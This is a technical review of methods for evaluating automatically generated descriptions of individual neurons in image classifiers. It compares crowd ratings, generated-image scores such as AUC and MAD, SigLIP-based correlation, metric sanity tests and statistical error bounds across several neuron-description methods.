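Describe-and-Dissect was rated highest in every layer, by margins much larger than the standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07. Its ratings hardly vary between layers, so they don't support the rise from 3.54 in layer1 to 4.24 in layer3 found in other ratings of the same method. In a smaller test with volunteers, its averages by layer were 3.77, 3.94, 4.28 and 3.78. The method seems to do about equally well at all depths, and the differences between layers change from one group of raters to the next.

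CLIP-Dissect's labels were rated higher here than in its own crowd study (3.82 versus 3.50 in layer4). The raters may have judged labels differently when they could compare them with others. Bai and colleagues also discarded about 27% of responses because the rater had picked one description as the best after rating another one higher.

This filter can't have removed all the careless answers. Someone who clicks at random will pass 36% of the time by picking one of the descriptions they rated highest. If all the discarded responses came from such people, about a fifth of the remaining ones did too. The true share is probably lower, since attentive people are sometimes inconsistent. Still, random answers would pull all four methods towards the same rating and make the real differences look smaller.

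The choice of images also matters. Bai and colleagues used the ten images with the highest mean activation, but MILAN learned from images ranked by maximum activation, so some of its descriptions may fit images that the raters never saw. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to take the comparison "with a grain of salt".

### How noisy the raters are

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, measured rater error directly. They chose ten ResNet-50 neurons and described each with an ImageNet class or a broader category, so that they could check raters' answers against ImageNet's labels. For each neuron, they used 600 images and had nine raters per image mark whether the concept was present. The raters were wrong about 23% of the time. A preprint of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues,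 2025), had estimated 13% from five neurons. Some of the apparent errors are probably mistakes or ambiguities in ImageNet's labels.

An error rate of 23% is especially harmful for rare concepts. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a geyser. One rater per image would correctly mark about 39 geysers and wrongly mark about 11,500 other images. A majority vote of three raters would still wrongly mark about 6,700, even if the raters made their mistakes independently.

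Agreement between raters was also low in the main study. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.274 for the ResNet-50 descriptions and 0.395 in the test with known answers. It was 0.774 when three of the authors rated some of the same test images, so much of the noise comes from the raters rather than the task. Poor descriptions also contribute, since MAIA sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't look for in a photograph.

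### Reducing the cost

*Beyond Top Activations* asks raters about images from across a neuron's whole activation range. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) that top images alone can't distinguish a correct description from one that is too general. The score is the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept. Having three people check all 50,000 validation images for one description would cost about $600, at 0.4 cents per answer. The study covered 1,000 descriptions, so the researchers needed a way to ask far fewer questions.

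Their main saving comes from choosing which images to show. Most random images neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron much, so they reveal little. SigLIP, the image-text model that also helped to produce the weighted-sum explanations, first estimates whether the concept is present in each image. An image is then more likely to be selected if both this estimate and the neuron's activation are far from average. The calculation gives these images less weight to avoid biasing the result, so an image with 20 times the usual chance of selection counts one twentieth as much. Choosing images this way reduces the number needed by a factor of about 13.

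The other saving comes from combining the votes with Bayes' rule instead of taking a majority. The researchers estimate the probability that the concept is present from the votes, the 23% error rate and a prior probability. With a prior of 5%, three "yes" votes out of three give a probability of 66%, but two out of three give only 15%, because the concept is so rare that two mistaken votes are the more likely explanation. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. The prior can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP's estimate for that image.

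Together, the two changes reduced the cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. It used 180 images and three raters for each description, and covered 100 neurons in layer4 of ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. These are the average correlations for ResNet-50, with standard errors of about 0.01:

| Method | Majority vote | Same prior for every image | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
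| Linear explanations, limited to one concept | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

Describe-and-Dissect's large lead over CLIP-Dissect disappears on this test, and there is no reliable difference between the two. The researchers suggest that methods using language models often produce descriptions that fit the top images but are too specific for the rest, and that their descriptions vary more in quality. They also ran Describe-and-Dissect with a different language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may have affected the result. In the 2025 preprint, which used half as many images and two raters, Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect (0.158 against 0.150) when every image had the same prior.

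Linear explanations rank first in every column, but the use of SigLIP may have favored them. Their concepts were chosen using SigLIP's estimates, and the last column also uses SigLIP to interpret the votes. Their advantage over CLIP-Dissect is clear with the SigLIP prior (p = 0.002) but uncertain without it (p = 0.06). Oikarinen and Weng, who co-wrote the study, also developed both methods.

An automatic score can be more accurate than human ratings. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that SigLIP alone is about as accurate as 800 human answers per description when every image has the same prior, or 100 answers when SigLIP supplies the prior. The study collected 540, so by that estimate its purely human scores are less accurate than SigLIP's, while the scores that combine the two are more accurate. However, the comparison used concepts from ImageNet's categories, and SigLIP may be less reliable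 for the vaguer descriptions that hidden neurons often receive.

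## Scoring descriptions against neuron activations

Asking people about enough images to test a description across a neuron's whole range is expensive, so researchers have developed automatic scores. These compare the neuron's activations for images that fit the description with its activations for images that don't. Labelled photographs rarely exist for a phrase such as "table-based exercise", so researchers either generate images from the description or use a model to estimate which existing photographs fit it.

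### Generating pictures of a description

*CoSy* (short for "concept synthesis") takes the first approach, in three steps:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes 50 pictures of the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images from its own dataset. The method records the neuron's mean activation for each image.
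3. A score compares the two groups of activations.

One of the two scores is an AUC, here the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph does. The other is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for controls) / standard deviation for controls

If the neuron's activations average 0.4 on the control pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.9 on the generated pictures, the MAD is 2.5/0.5 = 5. AUC reaches its maximum of 1 when every generated picture activates the neuron more than every control does, while MAD keeps rising as activations on the generated pictures increase.

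The researchers checked both scores on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, not including ResNet-50. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one, but the check doesn't show whether it can distinguish a correct description from a nearly correct one, which is the usual problem with hidden neurons.

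For ResNet-50, they scored descriptions of 50 random avgpool neurons in each of two copies:

| Method | ImageNet: AUC | ImageNet: MAD | Places365: AUC | Places365: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.96 | 4.62 | 0.94 | 3.54 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.95 | 4.98 | 0.92 | 3.73 |
| MILAN | 0.44 | −0.08 | 0.65 | 1.11 |

INVERT leads on AUC and CLIP-Dissect on MAD, both by small margins. INVERT chooses its labels by their AUC on real photographs, which may help its AUC score here. On the ImageNet copy, MILAN's descriptions did no better than random ones. Many were phrases like "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into images, so the image generator may account for part of the low score.

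### Predicting activations from a description

Oikarinen and Weng took the second approach to evaluate their linear explanations, which describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. They adapted a test that Steven Bills and colleagues developed for language models in 2023. A model receives only the description and an image, and predicts the neuron's activation. If the description is good, the predictions should be accurate.

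The predictor is a version of SigLIP. To turn its measure of image-text similarity into a probability, the researchers fitted two constants, a and b, using ImageNet's labels:

P = σ(a · (similarity + b))

The predicted activation is the weighted sum of these probabilities for a linear explanation, or the label's probability for a single label. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over 10,000 validation photographs not used to fit the explanations. Correlation does not depend on scale, so a label can score well without predicting the size of the activations.

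These are the average correlations for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50:

| Method | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations, SigLIP concepts | 0.231 | 0.218 | 0.265 | 0.377 |
| Linear explanations, ImageNet labels | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.292 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| Network Dissection | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| MILAN | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.092 |

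The best method accounts for about 14% of the variation in a typical layer4 neuron's activations, measured by squared correlation, and CLIP-Dissect accounts for 3.5%. Linear explanations combine several concepts, so they can cover more of a neuron's activations than a single label can.

A stricter version of the test puts the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones and measures how much the loss changes on each image:

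score = 1 − (total change with predictions) / (total change with the neuron's average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a constant equal to the neuron's average activation scores 0. In layer4, linear explanations with SigLIP concepts scored 0.073, CLIP-Dissect 0.022 and MILAN 0.014. Replacing the neuron's activations with predictions from the best descriptions therefore disturbed the network about 93% as much as replacing them with the constant.

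### Two lists and a metric

A method can do well on one of these scores and badly on another, so it matters which scores are reliable. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that the evaluations in 19 studies have the same basic form. Each uses a metric to compare two lists of numbers, with one entry per image (or pixel or word). One list holds the neuron's activations, and the other records how well the description fits each image.

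The evaluations differ in where the second list comes from and which metric they use. In CoSy, the list has a 1 for each generated picture and a 0 for each control. In Network Dissection, it comes from hand-labelled pixels, and the metric is IoU. When people judge whether a label fits a neuron's top images, their answers fill in the list for those images only.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the metric in this last case "recall". They treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so recall is the share of active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. Studies that treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two terms. For example, Gale and colleagues measured the recall of their butterfly neuron as the share of butterfly photographs that activated it, which Oikarinen and colleagues would call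 precision.

Suppose a neuron is active for images of two dogs and a cat but not for images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" is too general but has a recall of 1, because every active image shows an animal, while "dog" is too specific but has a precision of 1, because every dog activates the neuron. Of the labels "animal", "dog" and "pet", only "pet" has an IoU of 1, because it fits all three active images and none of the others.

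### Tests with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Both start with the correct concept for a neuron and change the labels that mark which images show it. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which simulates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until the number of positive labels has about doubled, which simulates a description that is too general. A useful metric should give a lower score in both cases.

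The table shows how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The real neurons come from vision and language models, and the ideal neurons are simulated to match their concept perfectly. A metric passes if its score fell in more than 90% of cases in all four columns.

| Metric | Missing labels, real neurons | Missing labels, ideal neurons | Extra labels, real neurons | Extra labels, ideal neurons | Passes |
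|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 100% | 96% | 89.5% | no |
| WPMI | 96% | 100% | 59% | 100% | no |
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% | no |
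| AUC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 60% | 100% | 100% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 60% | 100% | 100% | no |
| MAD | 60% | 60% | 99% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% | no |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 67% | 49% | 44% | no |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 100% | 60% | 20% | no |

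F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. In top-and-random sampling, half the images activate the neuron strongly and the other half are random. This sampling gives too much weight to the top images, which makes even correlation fail.

Inverse AUC measures how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the label applies, while plain AUC measures how well the label predicts whether the neuron is active. The table therefore lists the score that CoSy and INVERT call AUC as inverse AUC. Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing-labels test, so they can be the same for a description that is too specific as for the correct one.

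Most of the failures occur when neurons are rarely active. For ideal neurons active on more than 10% of images, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test. The problem is clearest with accuracy, since a label that applies to no image is 99% accurate for a neuron active on 1% of images.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can change the similarity score a lot. Correlation avoids this by subtracting the averages first. Correlation also did best in a test on neurons with known meanings, which measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, inverse AUC 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67.

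### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a neuron has the same nonzero activation on 10 of 1,000 images and zero activation on the rest. A label that applies to those 10 images and 10 others is too general, and one that applies to only 5 of the 10 is too specific.

| Label applies to | F1 | Correlation | AUC | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 10 active images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the 10 active images and 10 others | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
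| 5 of the active images | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.997 |

For the general label, half of the 20 labelled images are inactive, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.67. AUC is calculated by comparing each active image with each of the 990 inactive ones. The active image always has the label, and 980 of the inactive images don't. The other 10 are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is (980 + 5)/990 = 0.995. The 10 wrongly labelled images hardly affect the AUC because the other 980 inactive images are correctly unlabelled.

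Inverse AUC has the opposite weakness. It gives an almost perfect score here, even though the label misses half of the images that activate the neuron. All 5 labelled images activate the neuron, and 990 of the 995 unlabelled images do not, so the score is (990 + 2.5)/995 = 0.997.

### LINE's results on ResNet-50

*LINE* reports both CoSy scores and a SigLIP-based correlation for 100 avgpool neurons in each copy of ResNet-50:

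| Network | Score | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AUC | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | MAD | 5.28 | 3.56 | 2.81 | 3.40 |
| ImageNet | Correlation | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Places365 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Places365 | MAD | 4.27 | 3.69 | 2.04 | 2.74 |
| Places365 | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

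LINE has the highest AUC and MAD on both networks, and the differences are statistically significant. But its correlation on the ImageNet network is 0.081 (the paper prints correlations multiplied by ten), so its labels account for less than 1% of the variation in those neurons' activations. On Places365, Describe-and-Dissect has a clearly higher correlation than LINE.

Both results can be true of the same label. A high AUC means that pictures of the labelled thing activate the neuron more than most photographs do. The neuron may still respond to other things, and most of the variation in its activation may come from those.

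The rarity of the labelled thing also limits the correlation. For a label that either applies to an image or doesn't,

correlation = d · √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of images that the label applies to, and d is the difference in average activation between images with and without it, in standard deviations. For an ImageNet class name, p is 0.001. If real photographs of the class activated the neuron as much as LINE's generated pictures do (a d of about 5.28), the correlation would still be only 0.17. A broader label that applied to 3% of images, with a d of only 2, would reach 0.34. The narrower label would win on MAD, but the broader one would predict the neuron better.

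This may explain why Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC on ImageNet but the second-highest correlation. *LINE* attributes the low AUC to the vague phrases that cropping can produce. But CoSy also scores specific descriptions higher, so the same phrases could lower the AUC and raise the correlation.

AUC barely distinguishes between three labels for layer4 neuron 1388 in the ImageNet copy. LINE's "chameleon" and CLIP-Dissect's "lizard" both score 0.99, and INVERT's "viper" scores 0.98. A viper is a snake, so "lizard" and "viper" can't both be full descriptions, and neither is if the neuron responds to something broader, such as scaly skin. AUC can't show which description is right, because pictures of all three animals activate the neuron more than nearly all ordinary photographs do.

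AUC is more useful for rejecting labels that are clearly wrong. For avgpool neuron 1277, "geyser" and "fountains" both score 0.99, while INVERT's "pot" scores 0.52, close to chance. For neuron 1364 in the Places365 copy, LINE's "miniskirt" scores 0.88 and CLIP-Dissect's "bathroom" scores 0.97, which is evidence that this neuron responds to bathrooms.

Part of LINE's lead on ImageNet comes from its starting vocabulary. In *CoSy*, CLIP-Dissect chose from the dataset's class names and common English words, and its AUC was 0.95. In the comparison for *LINE*, it had only the common words, while LINE's search started from the ImageNet class names. Choosing the best name on LINE's initial scoreboard, without any search, gives an AUC of 0.92, already higher than those of all three competing methods. On Places365, where ImageNet names fit less well, this gives 0.88, slightly below CLIP-Dissect.

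Longer descriptions improve correlation more than AUC. Joining LINE's top three concepts with "and" raises the correlation from 0.081 to 0.111 on ImageNet and from 0.036 to 0.065 on Places365, but raises the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. *LINE* doesn't use the joined descriptions as its main labels because they can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### Weak points of generated images

Like LINE, CoSy depends on what the image generator can draw. The check in *CoSy* used class names such as "coffee mug", which generators draw well. Abstract patterns and colours without objects are harder. Ambiguous words are another problem. INVERT's "pot" refers to flowerpots, but a generator given only the word may draw a cooking pot.

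The wording of the prompt also affects the generated pictures. *CoSy* measured how similar they were to real photographs of the same class. For ImageNet, "realistic photo of a close up of" worked best, with a similarity of 0.72, and "a painting of" worst, at 0.64. For Places365, plain "photo of" worked better than asking for a close-up, which makes sense for scenes. The random seed matters less, at least for clear concepts. Across ten seeds, the AUC for six ImageNet classes averaged 0.998 and hardly changed.

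LINE and CoSy also use the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. If the generator adds an odd texture to its images of a certain phrase, and that texture activates the neuron, LINE is likely to choose the phrase and CoSy is likely to give it a high score. When LINE used a different generator, FLUX, its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on ImageNet and from 0.94 to 0.93 on Places365, still above competing methods.

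*LINE* reports that this change made little difference to correlation, which is true on average over all the networks tested. For the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, however, the correlation fell from 0.081 to 0.065, just below Describe-and-Dissect's 0.066, so LINE's first place on that score depends on the generator.

Another problem is that some control photographs may show the described thing. If the description is "dog", thousands of ImageNet controls contain dogs, but the test counts them all as images without one. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated data always has missing labels of this kind. Inverse AUC and MAD tolerate missing labels, so they are practical for generated pictures but fail the missing-labels test. The researchers suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on real photographs, then combining the two into F1.

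### Weak points of automatic labellers

Correlation scoring avoids generated pictures but depends on SigLIP recognising the concept. SigLIP may recognise rabbits but not a rare word such as "leporid", which means a member of the rabbit family. It may also make the same mistakes as the method whose descriptions it scores. Oikarinen and Weng used one SigLIP model to write linear explanations and a larger one to score them. When they replaced the scoring model with a version of CLIP, the linear explanations' average score in layer4 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, while CLIP-Dissect's fell only from 0.187 to 0.173. The linear explanations still scored highest, but using a related model to score them had exaggerated their lead.

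The score also depends on details of the set-up. CLIP-Dissect averages 0.187 in Oikarinen and Weng's test but 0.033 in *LINE*, although both use the final features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, ImageNet validation images and the same SigLIP model. The gap is too large to be explained by *LINE* testing only 100 neurons, but a difference in how the two studies turn SigLIP's output into predictions might explain it. Correlations from the two studies therefore aren't comparable, and only the rankings within each are informative.

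A low correlation is also hard to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng note that the neuron may have no simple description, the description may be poor, or the predictor may be inaccurate. They suspect the neurons themselves are a large part of the problem.

### Lower layers

In the correlation test, every method did worse in layer1 to layer3 than in layer4, and three of the five did worst in layer2. These lower scores don't prove that early neurons are harder to describe, because SigLIP rates whole images while an early neuron responds to small patches. A correct description such as "thin diagonal lines" could score badly because SigLIP fails to detect a few lines in one corner.

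*LINE* reports CoSy's AUC for lower layers of five networks, including both copies of ResNet-50. LINE is the only method whose average stays above 0.8 in every layer, and Describe-and-Dissect consistently scores poorly. LINE's result is surprising because the method starts with names of objects and animals, while early neurons respond mostly to colours and textures. *LINE* interprets the result as a sign that the search makes up for the poorly suited starting names.

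The bias of inverse AUC is another possible explanation. CLIP-Dissect labels several blue-green neurons in layer1 "snorkeling". An image generator prompted with that label will produce pictures full of blue-green water, which strongly activates these neurons, so the label should get a high AUC. Blue-green photographs without snorkellers would reveal the mistake, but they make up only a small part of the control set. A high AUC in an early layer may therefore mean only that pictures of the labelled subject usually contain the colour the neuron responds to.

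### Statistical guarantees

All these scores come from a limited sample of images, and another sample might favour a different label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) calculates how far a measured score can be from its true value. It treats describing a neuron as the reverse of machine learning, because training searches for a network that matches a human concept, while a description method searches for a concept that matches a neuron. Similar mathematics therefore applies to both.

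With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error is no larger than

accuracy: √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

inverse AUC: √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Here n is the number of images and ρ is the share that show the concept. A method that chooses among many concepts is more likely to find one that fits by luck, so for a list of C concepts, δ/C replaces δ. The chosen concept's true score is then within twice the resulting margin of the best score in the list.

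With 50,000 images, a list of 20,000 words and a probability of 95%, the margin for accuracy is 0.012. The margin for inverse AUC is 0.04 if the concept appears in 10% of images, but 0.37 if it appears in 0.1%, as an ImageNet class does. Twice 0.37 is more than the difference between the score for guessing and a perfect score, so the guarantee is nearly useless for rare concepts. These are worst-case margins, and actual errors are usually much smaller, especially when the AUC is close to 1.

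Yan and colleagues also simulated a concept that appears in 0.1% of images, and accuracy again had the smallest error of the five metrics they compared. They suggest switching from AUC to another metric for rare concepts. But accuracy fails both label tests, so even a precise estimate of accuracy is little evidence of whether a description is right. IoU passes both tests, and its margin of error depends on the number of images that activate the neuron, show the concept or both. Researchers can therefore add images until that number is large enough.

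Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how stable a label is. They resample the original images to create many probing sets, run a description method on each, and see how often the label changes. From the results, they build a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. For a neuron like 1388, the set might contain both "chameleon" and "lizard". The guarantee covers errors from sampling images, but not labeller mistakes or concepts missing from the list.
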